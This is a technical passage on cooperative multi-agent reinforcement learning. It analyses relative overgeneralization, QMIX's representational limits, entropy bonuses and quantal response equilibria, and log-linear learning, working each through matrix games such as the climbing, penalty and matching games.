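If averaging over partners causes the problem, evaluating actions differently should remove it even when partners explore just as much. Wei and Luke contrast average-based learners with maximum-based ones, which rate each action by the highest reward it has ever produced. In the climbing game, a maximum-based agent 1 rates A at 11, B at 7 and C at 6, and chooses A. However, such a learner overrates any action with random rewards, because it keeps only the highest one. In the penalty game it rates A and C equally, so one learner can still choose A while the other chooses C.

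*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuous range between the two kinds of learner. Its entropic version replaces the average of Q with (1/β) log E[exp(βQ)], which approaches the ordinary average as β goes to 0 and the maximum as β grows. Against a uniform partner in the climbing game, agent 1 switches its preference from C to A at a β of about 0.13. At β = 0.2 it rates A at 6.0 and C at 4.3, and agent 2 also prefers A. The exploration is unchanged, which is good evidence that averaging caused the problem. The paper's recursion for separate agents assumes deterministic transitions, so it does not address how to tell a partner's mistakes from bad luck in the environment.

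*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to policy gradients by replacing negative advantages with zero, so a failed attempt at coordination no longer lowers the probability of the action the agent tried.

### Policy gradients with continuous actions

Policy gradients also involve this averaging. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) derives the gradient for one agent among several and shows that it weights each of the agent's actions by the joint value averaged over the partners' current policies.

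They make the same criticism of MADDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions whose critic takes every agent's actions as input. The critic can learn the values of the best joint behaviour. But when MADDPG updates one agent's policy, it takes the partners' actions from stored experience, so the agent improves its response to its partners' past behaviour.

Wei and colleagues test this on a game with one state and two agents, each of which chooses a number. The reward is the larger of

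f₁ = −0.8 × [((a₁ + 5)/3)² + ((a₂ + 5)/3)²] and f₂ = 10 − (a₁ − 5)² − (a₂ − 5)².

The first formula gives a broad peak of height 0 at (−5,−5), and the second gives a narrow peak of height 10 at (5,5). The gradient leads to the broad peak from almost everywhere in the joint-action space.

Their alternative, multiagent soft Q-learning, adds an entropy bonus. Each agent learns a policy over joint actions but carries out only its own part. The temperature starts at 1, which spreads the policy widely. After 100 of the 150 training epochs, it falls to 0.001 over 15 epochs, which commits the agents to one peak. The method reached the better peak in 72% of 50 runs, while MADDPG never did.

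The result shows that agents can escape the broad peak, but not which change was responsible, because the method introduces both the high temperature and the search over joint actions. The game is also not a clear case of relative overgeneralization. If actions run from −10 to 10 and the partner acts uniformly at random, an action of 5 is worth about −3.9 on average and an action of −5 about −5.2, so wide exploration favours the better peak. If the partner varies only between −5 and 5, the action of −5 is worth more. MADDPG may fail here as much because it searches locally from a poor starting point as because the partner explores too much.

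### When the value function cannot represent the payoffs

QMIX has a related weakness. Because its team value never falls when an agent's own value rises, each agent must rank its actions in the same order whatever its partners do. Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, call payoffs that break this rule nonmonotonic. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, give an example:

| | A | B | C |
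|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 (optimal) | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

An agent should rank A above B when its partner plays A, and B above A when its partner plays B. QMIX can represent only one of these orders.

Son and colleagues trained QMIX on this game for 20,000 steps with both agents choosing entirely at random, so that each joint action came up about 2,200 times. QMIX estimated the value of (A,A) at −8.08, gave the same estimate to the four other cells involving A, and put the remaining cells close to 0. It estimated −8.08 because the average payoff across the five cells involving A is −8. Their own method, QTRAN, learns an unrestricted joint value and requires only that the agents' individual values agree with it about the best joint action. QTRAN estimated (A,A) at 8.00 and chose it.

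In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) argue that such failures do not depend on exploration or computing power. They consider an ideal QMIX that is given every payoff and finds the monotonic function with the smallest squared error, weighting all joint actions equally. For Son and colleagues' matrix, they report a best fit of −12 in the five cells where at least one agent plays A and 0 elsewhere.

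That fit has a squared error of 400, all of it from (A,A). Raising the five cells to −8 reduces the error to 320. A function that gives (A,A) its true value of 8 and every other cell −6 is also monotonic, has an error of only 288, and selects the optimal action. So training in Son and colleagues' experiment settled on a worse fit than monotonicity allows.

A small change to the example supports the general claim of Rashid and colleagues. If the reward for (A,A) were 5 instead of 8, the best fit would put −8.6 in the five cells. Its error would be 231, compared with 288 for the fit that selects A. An ideal QMIX would then choose a joint action with a reward of 0, even with complete knowledge of the game. Mahajan and colleagues prove a similar result for games with any number of agents and at least three actions per agent. In their two-agent, three-action case, uniform sampling can lead QMIX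 to choose a joint action worth 10 when another is worth up to 15.

Rashid and colleagues point out that QMIX can represent the optimal policy even where its monotonicity restriction prevents it from representing the payoffs, because every deterministic joint policy is the best choice under some monotonic function. They therefore give the worse joint actions less weight in the fit, and prove that with a small enough weight the best fit always selects an optimal joint action.

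In practice the agents' exploration sets the weights, because QMIX trains on the joint actions they sample. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rarely sampling the optimal joint action is itself a cause of underestimation. Son and colleagues' matrix supports this. If both agents currently prefer B and explore epsilon-greedily with ε = 0.1, the best monotonic fit values (A,A) at about −11.7. The best fit does not select A until ε exceeds about 0.95. Zhang and colleagues propose directing exploration towards actions that have brought high returns, rather than simply exploring more.

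Mahajan and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that for a fixed training time, more epsilon-greedy exploration lowers QMIX's chance of learning the best action. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats this finding in its account of QMIX's limits. However, Mahajan and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on the probability of failure rises with exploration. For two agents, three actions and 10,000 steps, the bound is uninformative at ε = 0.1, about 65% at 0.2 and over 99% at 0.3. The probability itself may not rise with every increase in ε.

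The two arguments are compatible because they concern different payoffs and starting points. In Mahajan and colleagues' game, even uniform sampling leads agents to the wrong action. Agents that already favour the optimal joint action can fit its value if they explore little enough, but more exploration dilutes the data that kept the fit correct. In Son and colleagues' game, agents that favour the wrong action need more samples of the right one, and uniform sampling provides just enough of them for the best fit.

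### Too much exploration or too little

Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the poor equilibria that QMIX and MAPPO reach to exploratory policies. Their example is a stag hunt in which two agents get 4 each if both play A and 2 each if both play B. If they mismatch, the one playing B gets 3 and the one playing A gets nothing. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, A earns 2 on average and B earns 2.5. Agent 1 therefore plays B more often, which makes A even less attractive to agent 2. Pareto Actor-Critic avoids this by evaluating each action as if the partners would respond in the best possible way, which makes A worth 4 and B worth 3.

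Liu and colleagues argue the opposite, that agents explore too little and should keep their policies random. We can tell which explanation fits a game by comparing the expected payoff of the agent's strategy in an optimal equilibrium with that of its best alternative, when the partner chooses actions uniformly at random.

| Game | Optimal action | Best alternative | A uniform partner favours |
|---|---|---|---|
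| Two-action game | 1 | 0.5 | the optimal action |
| Matching game | −6.7 | −10 | the optimal action |
| Penalty game, k = −4 | 2 | 0.7 | the optimal actions |
| Penalty game, k = −100 | −30 | 0.7 | the safe action |
| Climbing game, agent 1 | −6.3 | 3.7 | the safe action |
| Matrix of Son and colleagues | −5.3 | −4 | the safe actions |
| Stag hunt of Christianos and colleagues | 2 | 2.5 | the safe action |

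Liu and colleagues' account fits the first three games, where agents do poorly if they start near a poor equilibrium or commit to one early, and enough randomness would make the optimal action attractive again. In the other four games, that much randomness makes the safe action attractive. Keeping policies close to uniform in the climbing game would preserve the conditions that lead both agents to choose C.

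Christianos and colleagues have a more natural starting point than Liu and colleagues, who assume that agents lean towards A. Policy-gradient agents usually begin with nearly uniform policies, often with an entropy bonus that dominates the early updates. But the stag hunt is a weak example for teams with one reward. If the two hunters share their rewards equally, each receives 1.5 for a mismatch. Against a uniform partner, A then averages 2.75 and B, the safe action, only 1.75, so B loses its advantage. The climbing and penalty games better support Christianos and colleagues' argument.

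This reversal is an instance of the rule that, when two agents share one reward and have two actions each, the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Suppose (a,a) pays w, (b,b) pays a smaller amount z, and the two mismatches pay x and y. Both x and y are below z because (b,b) is a strict equilibrium. The product of the agents' losses from deviating alone is therefore larger at (a,a), where it is (w − x)(w − y), than at (b,b), where it is (z − x)(z − y), so (a,a) is risk-dominant.

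The two agents may initially favor different actions. With w = 10, z = 9, x = 0 and y = 8, where y is the reward when agent 1 plays b and agent 2 plays a, a uniform partner makes b better for agent 1 and a better for agent 2. Exact projected gradient ascent from uniform policies still takes them to (a,a). The two basins meet where the agents' probabilities of playing a sum to (2z − x − y)/(w + z − x − y). This threshold is below 1 whenever w exceeds z, so uniform policies, whose probabilities sum to 1, start in the basin of (a,a).

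Adding a third action can break this result, even if the action duplicates an existing one. In the example from *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two agents receive 3 if both play A, −6 if only one does and 0 if neither does. A is the better choice when the partner plays it more than 40% of the time. With only A and B available, a partner who chooses uniformly at random plays A half the time, and the agent learns A. Adding C, an exact copy of B, reduces that share to a third, and the agent learns to avoid A. Son and colleagues' matrix has the same structure, with a threshold of 37.5%.

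Adding agents can have the same effect even when each has only two actions. Suppose three agents receive 3 if all play a, −3 if exactly two do, 0 if one does and 1 if none does. All playing a is a strict equilibrium, and so is all playing b. But if an agent's two partners choose uniformly at random, it averages −0.75 by playing a and −0.5 by playing b, because both partners play a only a quarter of the time. The agent prefers a only if each partner plays it more than about 53% of the time.

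## Analysis of adding an entropy bonus

Under the standard objective, agents gradually stop playing actions that earn low rewards with their current partners. An entropy bonus changes the objective so that some randomness is always beneficial, which keeps rare actions in use. At a high enough temperature, the bonus can also eliminate a poor equilibrium, but in some games it eliminates the optimal one instead.

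### The altered objective and its equilibria

The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how random it is. A deterministic policy has an entropy of 0, and a uniform policy over three actions has an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10. Liu and colleagues add the entropy of every agent's policy to the shared reward at each step, which gives the maximum-entropy objective:

J(π) = E[ Σ over steps of ( reward + T × Σ over agents of H(πᵢ) ) ].

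At a temperature T of 0, this is the standard objective.

If its partners' policies stay fixed, an agent maximises this objective by following the Boltzmann rule, with π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)/T). Here Q(a) is the action's average value against those partners, including future bonuses. A joint policy in which every agent does this is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the idea to describe human players who make mistakes. In a QRE, players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, and each player's beliefs account for the others' mistakes (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*). As T falls to zero, QREs approach Nash equilibria.

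The bonus counteracts the shrinking updates that make recovery slow under the standard objective. *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the gradient for a softmax policy in a one-state game. The derivative for action a is π(a) × (Q(a) − T log π(a) − V), where V is now the average reward plus the agent's own bonus. As the action becomes rare, −T log π(a) grows without limit, so the bracketed factor eventually turns positive and the action's probability stops falling.

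That point may still be far too low to matter. At (A,A) in the matching game, C is worth 25 less than A. An agent's probability of playing C settles at about one in 72 billion at T = 1 and about one in 130 at T = 5. The effect of a temperature therefore depends on its size relative to the differences between rewards.

### HASAC's sequential update

Liu and colleagues build this objective into HASAC (heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic), which updates agents one after another as HAPPO does. In its idealised form, each round has four steps:

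1. The critic computes the value of every joint action under the current policies, including future entropy bonuses.
2. The algorithm draws a random order for the agents.
3. The first agent averages the joint values over its partners' current policies and adopts the Boltzmann policy for those averages.
4. Each later agent does the same, using the new policies of the agents before it and the old policies of those after it.

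The practical version replaces exact values with a neural network trained on stored experience, and takes gradient steps towards the Boltzmann policies.

Liu and colleagues prove that the idealised rounds never lower the maximum-entropy objective and that the joint policy converges to a QRE. A game can have several QREs, and the theorem does not determine which one the policy reaches. The guarantee covers the reward plus the bonus, so the reward itself may fall from one round to the next. HASAC can therefore pass through lower-reward joint policies to reach better ones, where HAPPO would get stuck.

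The matching game shows this at T = 10. From the same starting policies as before (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for A, B and C), agent 1 moves to 0.53, 0.21 and 0.26. The average reward falls from −8.2 to −8.7, but the entropy bonus rises by more than that. Agent 2 now faces a partner who plays C more often, and moves to 0.44, 0.22 and 0.34. When agent 1 updates again, C has become its best action.

### Temperatures in the matching game

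Liu and colleagues calculate exactly where these updates end at six temperatures. The rewards in the table follow from their probabilities.

| Temperature | Final probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward if agents keep acting randomly | Reward if each plays its most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.985, 0.008, 0.008 | 4.3 | 5 |
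| 10 | 0.022, 0.022, 0.956 | 16.5 | 20 |
| 15 | 0.128, 0.135, 0.737 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.251, 0.279, 0.470 | −7.3 | 20 |

At temperatures of 1, 2 and 5, the bonus does not move the agents away from A. At 10, 15 and 20 they prefer C, but at 15 and 20 they mismatch so often that they would do better at the poor equilibrium, which has a payoff of 5. The higher temperatures are useful only if the agents stop randomising afterwards.

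Solving the QRE equations numerically shows that the equilibrium near A exists up to a temperature of about 7.9. From Liu and colleagues' starting policies, however, the sequential updates reach C at a temperature a little below 7. The bonus can therefore move agents out of a poor equilibrium's basin of attraction at temperatures too low to remove the equilibrium itself.

When Liu and colleagues trained HASAC on this game, the results mostly agreed with the exact calculation of its updates. The trained agents played (C,C) 91% of the time at T = 10 and 56% at T = 15, against 91% and 54% in the calculation. At T = 5, though, the trained agents always played (C,C), whereas the calculation puts them at A. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the critic learns from randomly sampled past experience, which adds noise to the updates. This is plausible because T = 5 also has a QRE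 in which both agents play C more than 99.9% of the time, so noise only has to push them from one basin into the other. They did not test the explanation, and one result at one temperature is little evidence of how often noise would have this effect.

### Why Proposition 1 cannot be right as stated

HASAC's theorem relies partly on a stronger claim, Proposition 1 in Liu and colleagues' paper. According to this proposition, one round of sequential updates produces the joint policy closest to the Boltzmann distribution over *joint* actions in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). The paper considers only joint policies that are product policies. Among these, the one that minimises the divergence also has the highest sum of expected value and entropy bonus, so the proposition implies that a single round reaches a global optimum.

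Their own low-temperature results contradict this. In a one-state game the values of joint actions do not depend on the current policies (apart from a constant for future bonuses), so one round should take the agents to the best product policy. But at T = 1 the agents go to (A,A), even though the altered objective is about 5 near (A,A) and about 20 near (C,C).

The error is in how the proof adds up the agents' individual choices. It compares each agent's new policy with a rival policy while the agents earlier in the order follow their new policies. It then treats the sum of these comparisons as the value of the rival joint policy, in which the earlier agents would follow their rival policies too. For example, when the rival joint policy is for both agents to play C, agent 1 evaluates C against a partner who plays it 20% of the time, and agent 2 evaluates C against a partner who has just moved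 towards A, so neither agent evaluates C against a partner who always plays C.

Monotonic improvement still holds, since it requires comparing the new joint policy only with the old one. An agent that keeps its old policy has an average advantage of zero whatever the agents before it do, so in that case the sum is correct. Convergence to a QRE does not need the global claim either, because it requires only that no agent can improve the objective alone. However, HASAC is not guaranteed to find the best joint policy, even for its own altered objective.

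### How a poor equilibrium disappears

In the two-action game, one can calculate exactly when the bonus removes the poor equilibrium. If an agent's partner plays a with probability p, action a is worth 3p − 1 more than action b. Each agent's probability of a rises with its partner's, so in any QRE the two must be equal, and p satisfies

T log(p/(1 − p)) = 3p − 1.

At low temperatures this equation has three solutions, one near each deterministic equilibrium and an unstable one between them. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, work out when such solutions merge. At the critical temperature, the two sides of the equation must have the same value and the same slope. The slope condition here is T = 3p(1 − p), and solving both conditions gives p ≈ 0.12 and T ≈ 0.32.

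| Temperature | Probability of a in the poor QRE | Probability of a in the good QRE | Average reward in the good QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.0075 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.062 | 0.999 | 1.99 |
| 0.32 | 0.107 | 0.998 | 1.99 |
| 1 | none | 0.804 | 1.33 |

Just above 0.32, agents reach the good QRE from any starting policies and lose less than 1% of the best reward to the randomness of their actions. This is the strongest argument for an entropy bonus. The bonus changes the shape of the objective so that its slope near (b,b) leads away from that corner. Extra exploration cannot explain the result, because the calculation uses exact values and involves no sampling. Garrido-Merchán similarly argues that entropy stabilises multi-agent training for a reason unrelated to exploration.

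*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) generalises the example to agents who raise their temperature and then lower it again. The paper studies a continuous-time version of Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration and proves that it converges to QREs in potential games, which include common-reward games. For two agents with two actions each, it shows that if both agents favour the same equilibrium when their partner acts uniformly at random, enough exploration moves them to the risk-dominant equilibrium, where they stay after exploration ends. This holds even if only one agent raises its temperature.

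Raising the entropy bonus and then lowering it again can help or hurt. In a stag hunt that pays each agent 3 if both hunt stag and 1.5 if both hunt hare, agents that began near the better equilibrium moved permanently to the worse one. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that such a cycle can multiply or divide the agents' rewards by an arbitrarily large factor. Harm cannot arise this way when two agents with two actions each share one reward, because the risk-dominant equilibrium is then also the optimal one.

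When the agents lean different ways, the result is less predictable because it depends on when and how strongly each agent explores. This happens in some common-reward games, including the earlier example with rewards of 10 and 9 for matching and 0 and 8 for mismatching.

### Starting hot and cooling slowly

If a high temperature removes poor equilibria and a low one avoids mismatches that reduce reward, an obvious plan is to start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. At a very high temperature, the only QRE is close to uniform play. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost all games, a single path of QREs leads from this QRE to one particular Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero.

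*Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2021) turns this into an algorithm. It starts from uniform policies and lowers the temperature a little at a time, each time adjusting the policies until no agent can gain much by deviating. Gemp and colleagues prove that it reaches the end of the path if its gradients are exact, the steps are small enough, and the path neither branches nor turns back towards higher temperatures. The guarantee does not hold with sampled gradients, but they used the method to approximate equilibria in games with up to seven players and 21 actions each.

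These methods aim to select an equilibrium, but nothing in them ensures that it is the best one. At high temperatures, an action's probability differs from uniform in proportion to how far its average reward against uniformly random partners is above or below the mean across actions. The path therefore starts by shifting probability toward actions that earn above-average reward against such partners.

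Starting at a high temperature and lowering it works in the matching game. As T falls from 20 to 5, reading the table of HASAC's results from the bottom up, the probability of C rises from 0.470 to 0.737, then to 0.956, and finally above 0.999. If the temperature falls slowly, the agents reach (C,C), however strongly they favoured A before it was raised.

In the climbing game, a uniform partner favours C, which is not part of the optimal equilibrium. Solving for the QRE at successively lower temperatures gives this path:

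| Temperature | Agent 1: A, B, C | Agent 2: A, B, C | Most probable joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | 0.16, 0.39, 0.45 | (C,C), which pays 5 |
| 5 | 0.00, 0.43, 0.57 | 0.01, 0.66, 0.33 | (C,B), which pays 6 |
| 2 | 0.00, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.00, 0.89, 0.11 | (B,B), which pays 7 |
| 1 | 0.00, 0.73, 0.27 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | (B,B), which pays 7 |

Cooling takes the agents back along the same path to the poor equilibrium, (B,B). Slower cooling would not help, since they are already on that path. Heating is harmful in this game because the QRE near (A,A) disappears at a temperature between 8 and 8.5. A pair that had found the optimal equilibrium would lose it above that point and then cool to (B,B).

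In the penalty game with k = −100, cooling from a high temperature can lead the agents to (A,A), with a reward of 10, even though a uniform partner favours the safe action B. The agents lean towards B at first, and play it 54% of the time at T = 25. If they treat A and C exactly alike throughout, they end at (B,B) with a reward of 2. But below a temperature of about 25 this balance between A and C is unstable. If one agent plays A slightly more often than C, its partner has a strong reason to avoid C, since that risks the penalty of 100, and the difference grows with each update. At T = 20 both agents settle at about 47% A, 49% B and 4% C. Because they now rarely play C, A is no longer dangerous, and further cooling takes them to (A,A).

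Cooling too quickly can still lead agents to B here. If they start from uniform policies at a fixed temperature of 1, sequential updates take both agents to B before any preference between A and C develops. With a mild penalty of k = −4, A and C already have higher expected payoffs than B against a uniform partner, and the agents choose between the two optimal equilibria at a temperature of about 5.

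The penalty game also shows why the conditions on the path matter, because its symmetric path loses stability. The two-action game has three QREs at temperatures below 0.32. Garrido-Merchán's explanation that cooling succeeds because the solution at each temperature is unique and locally stable is therefore too strong. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes another complication, where the path turns back on itself. Agents who keep cooling past such a point may jump to another stable equilibrium, and if there are several candidates, the theory does not determine which one they reach.

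### How strong the bonus must be for a guarantee

Two convergence theorems avoid these complications by making the bonus so strong that agents no longer depend on where they start. Sun and colleagues consider agents who each follow their own natural policy gradient, a gradient step rescaled to the geometry of probability distributions. With step size η, an agent's new probability for action a is proportional to

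π(a)^(1 − ηT) × exp(η × Q(a)).

The analysis assumes a one-state game with rewards between 0 and 1, in which every agent knows the exact average value of each of its actions. K is the total number of actions, summed over all agents. If the temperature T is more than 2K and the step size η is below 1/(T − 2K), then the most any agent could gain by deviating from the current joint policy, including the entropy bonus, shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. With η = 1/T that factor is 2K/T, so at T = 4K, twice the minimum temperature, the bound on the gain halves at every step.

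When rewards differ by at most 1, the minimum temperature for two agents with three actions each is 12, and no action can then have a probability above 35.2%. The matching game's rewards span 40 points, which raises the minimum to 480. At that temperature, agents play C 33.5% of the time and receive an average reward of about −9.4, although the poor QRE already disappears at 7.9. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions prevent the QRE from approximating a Nash equilibrium.

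They also ran the algorithm on randomly generated games with three agents, where it failed to converge with little or no bonus but converged at temperatures lower than the theorem requires. But each agent in those games had its own random rewards. Agents with conflicting interests can keep changing their strategies in response to one another indefinitely, whereas agents who share a reward usually do converge, and the problem is that they may converge to a poor equilibrium. *DICE* (2026), which applies QREs to teams of language models, proves that the QRE is unique under a similar condition, with a threshold that also grows with the number of agents. It notes that a much lower temperature is enough when agents affect one another only weakly.

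Zhang and colleagues prove a result for many states. Their bonus weights the entropy in each local state by a fixed number instead of by how often the agent visits that state. They prove global convergence if

bonus weight > L / ω,

where L is a bound on the curvature of the average reward and ω is the smallest of the fixed state weights. An agent's state weights sum to 1, so ω is at most one divided by its number of local states, and the required bonus rises as states are added. The proof also assumes that every action keeps some minimum probability throughout training.

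Average reward is not concave in the agents' separate policies, but entropy is. If the entropy bonus is strong enough to make their sum strictly concave, the sum has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. With fixed step sizes, the gap to the best value of this altered objective shrinks geometrically, down to a remaining error caused by sampling, the approximate critic and ignoring distant agents. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the sampling error falls in proportion to log N/√N after N steps. This guarantee covers the final policy, while the guarantee without the bonus covers only an average or the best policy during training.

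The peak maximizes the altered objective, not the original reward, and the two-action game shows how much reward this can lose. In that game, the curvature bound L must be at least 1.5, so the theorem requires a bonus weight above 1.5. At a weight of 1.5, the best policies under the altered objective play a only 66% of the time and get an average reward of 0.98, which is less than the reward of 1 at the poor equilibrium the bonus was meant to remove.

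The agents could then switch to their most probable action and receive 2. This works because, in this game, a is the best response to a partner who plays uniformly at random. In the climbing game, however, the same switch at T = 10 gives (C,C), with a reward of 5. Zhang and colleagues call the bonus "a remedy rather than a universal fix" because their guarantee requires a strong bonus.

### When the policies miss the best joint action

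Agents that switch to their most probable actions after training may also fail to play the joint action with the highest value under their own critic. *ME-IGM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in maximum-entropy methods that split a team value into separate values for each agent. In QMIX, each agent can pick the action with the highest value. Maximum-entropy versions train a separate random policy for each agent, and that policy need not rank the actions in the same order as the agent's values.

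Chen and colleagues show the effect with FOP, an earlier maximum-entropy method, on Son and colleagues' matrix, in which A is the optimal but risky action. After 10,000 training steps, FOP's critic estimated every payoff in the matrix correctly, but its policies gave A a probability of 0.21 and each safe action about 0.40. On a StarCraft task with five units per side, they also found a large average gap over five runs between the estimated value of the joint actions FOP chose and the highest value available.

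They attribute this misalignment to the lack of any explicit constraint tying policies to values. But in the matrix game, FOP's agents may have been responding correctly to each other's randomness, since a QRE of the game at a temperature of about 8 has almost the same probabilities, 0.21 for A and the rest split evenly. In that case, a more accurate policy network would not have changed their preference.

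The remedy is to derive each policy from the agent's values through a small neural network with non-negative weights, which can stretch or compress the differences between values but cannot change their order. Training fits the sum of the agents' transformed values to the team value. Each agent plays the Boltzmann policy for its own transformed values, so its most probable action is always the one it values most. This method weakens the guarantee of improvement, because a sum of separate values cannot match every team value. A policy update may lower the team value by an amount that depends on the size of the mismatch and on how far the policies move.

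Applied to QMIX, the method learned to play (A,A) with probability 1. Ordinary QMIX again preferred the safe actions, valuing every joint action involving A at −8.5. Policies aligned with those values would also have avoided A, so alignment alone cannot explain the method's success. The method also learned different team values. It correctly valued (A,A) at 8 but valued the four safe joint actions between −28 and −32, although their true payoff is 0.

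Chen and colleagues argue that HASAC ignores the same misalignment, though their demonstration uses only FOP.

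## Analysis of persistent noise

With an entropy bonus, each agent responds to its partners' policies, averaging over everything they might do. In the early 1990s, game theorists studied agents who instead respond to their partners' current actions and keep making occasional random choices. In a common-reward game, one rule of this kind can keep agents at the optimal equilibrium nearly all the time, wherever they start, though they may take an extremely long time to reach it.

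### Log-linear learning

Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, describe the rule, which goes back to work by Blume in 1993. Each round has three steps:

1. The process picks one agent at random, and the others repeat their current actions.
2. The chosen agent looks up the reward that each of its actions would bring against those current actions.
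3. It plays each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/T), where T is the temperature.

Suppose two joint actions, x and y, differ only in one agent's action. The probability of moving from x to y in one round is exp(r(y)/T)/(nS), where r is the shared reward, n is the number of agents and S is the sum of exp(reward/T) over the moving agent's options. The probability of moving from y to x is exp(r(x)/T)/(nS), with the same S because the other agents' actions are the same in both. If the probability of each joint action is proportional to exp(r/T), the flow from x to y is proportional to exp((r(x) + r(y))/T)/(nS), and so is the flow from y to x. The flows between every such pair cancel, so the distribution does not change. Agents can get from any joint action to any other, so this is the only stable distribution, and the process approaches it from any starting point.

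In the long run, each joint action is played with probability proportional to exp(shared reward/T), so a low temperature T concentrates play on the best one. The proof needs a common reward, or at least a potential function in its place, because the same function has to describe the incentives of whichever agent moves. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) notes that physicists call this process Glauber dynamics.

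### Better selection means longer waits

In the matching game, (C,C) pays 20 and (A,A) pays 5, so the long-run odds of (C,C) over (A,A) are exp(15/T). To leave (A,A), one agent must first accept a drop from 5 to −20 by switching to C, which it does with a probability of about exp(−25/T). If its partner revises next, the partner sees C and almost certainly follows, but if the first agent revises again before then, it almost certainly goes back to A.

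| Temperature | Odds of (C,C) over (A,A) | Long-run share of (C,C) | Chance that a revising agent at (A,A) switches to C | Average revisions from (A,A) to (C,C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 million | 99.995% | 1 in 72 billion | 7.2 trillion |
| 2 | 1,808 | 99.3% | 1 in 268,000 | 2.5 million |
| 5 | 20 | 84% | 1 in 150 | 470 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 59% | 1 in 14 | 35 |

Selection is almost perfect at a temperature of 1 but would take longer than a human lifetime, while a temperature of 5 gives a tolerable result within a few hundred revisions. The waits in the last column are so long at low temperatures partly because half of the escapes from (A,A) lead to (B,B), and leaving (B,B) requires a payoff loss of 30, compared with 25 for (A,A).

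At T = 5, agents using log-linear learning average 18.2 wherever they start. With an entropy bonus at the same temperature, they average 4.3 or about 19.9, depending on which QRE they reach. Log-linear learning therefore makes the average reward independent of the starting point, though lower than at the better QRE. The tradeoff is that the agents revisit the poor equilibria from time to time.

The climbing game, where slow cooling of an entropy bonus leads to the poor equilibrium, is much easier. At T = 1 the odds of (A,A) over (B,B) are exp(4), or 55 to 1, and the agents play (A,A) 97% of the time. Starting from (B,B), they reach (A,A) after about 3,300 revisions on average. The penalty of 30 hardly matters because they can get there without incurring it. Agent 1 moves from B to C, which lowers the reward only from 7 to 6. Agent 2 occasionally moves to A, for a reward of 0, and agent 1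 then follows to A for 11. But the temperature has to be low compared with the reward gap of 4 between the two equilibria. At T = 5 the agents play (A,A) only 41% of the time.

### Why this does not contradict the QRE results

QRE and log-linear learning use the same exponential formula, but they favour different equilibria in the climbing game because the agents put different values into it. In a QRE, the score for A is an average over the partner's possible actions, so it includes the penalty for playing A when the partner plays B. In log-linear learning, an agent whose partner is playing A compares the payoff of 11 for A with payoffs of 0 and −30 for the other actions. Relative overgeneralization cannot occur because the agent does not average over what its partner might play.

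Responding to actual actions also correlates the agents' play. In the matching game at T = 5, each agent plays C 84% of the time, B 11% and A 4%, and the two match in 99.8% of rounds. Two agents who drew independently from those proportions would match only 73% of the time and average 8.9 instead of 18.2. A QRE is a fixed point of independent policies, so it cannot represent this correlation. The long-run distribution of log-linear learning is the Boltzmann distribution over *joint* actions. HASAC's Proposition 1 is an attempt to approximate that distribution with separate policies. Log-linear learning lets agents who each control only their own action behave, over time, like the central learner who faced no valley in the two-action game.

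### What the guarantee requires

The agents must revise one at a time. If both revise at once, each responds to an action that the other is about to abandon. In the penalty game, a pair at (A,C) will move to (C,A) and back, receiving k each time. If two agents always revise together, the long-run distribution of their joint actions is the product of their separate distributions, so their actions are independent. At k = −100 and T = 1, each plays A half the time and C half the time, and the average reward is about −45, compared with almost 10 for agents who take turns. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, study how far the rule's structural requirements, including one-at-a-time revision, can be relaxed.

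The revising agent must also know the reward each of its actions would yield against its partners' current actions. Maddux and colleagues weaken this requirement. In one variant, the agent compares its current action with only one alternative, and they prove a similar convergence time. They also show that small errors in the observed rewards have a limited effect. Learning those rewards by trial and error is harder, because the partners must keep their actions fixed while the agent samples. If they don't, the agent's estimates become averages over their behaviour, and relative overgeneralization returns.

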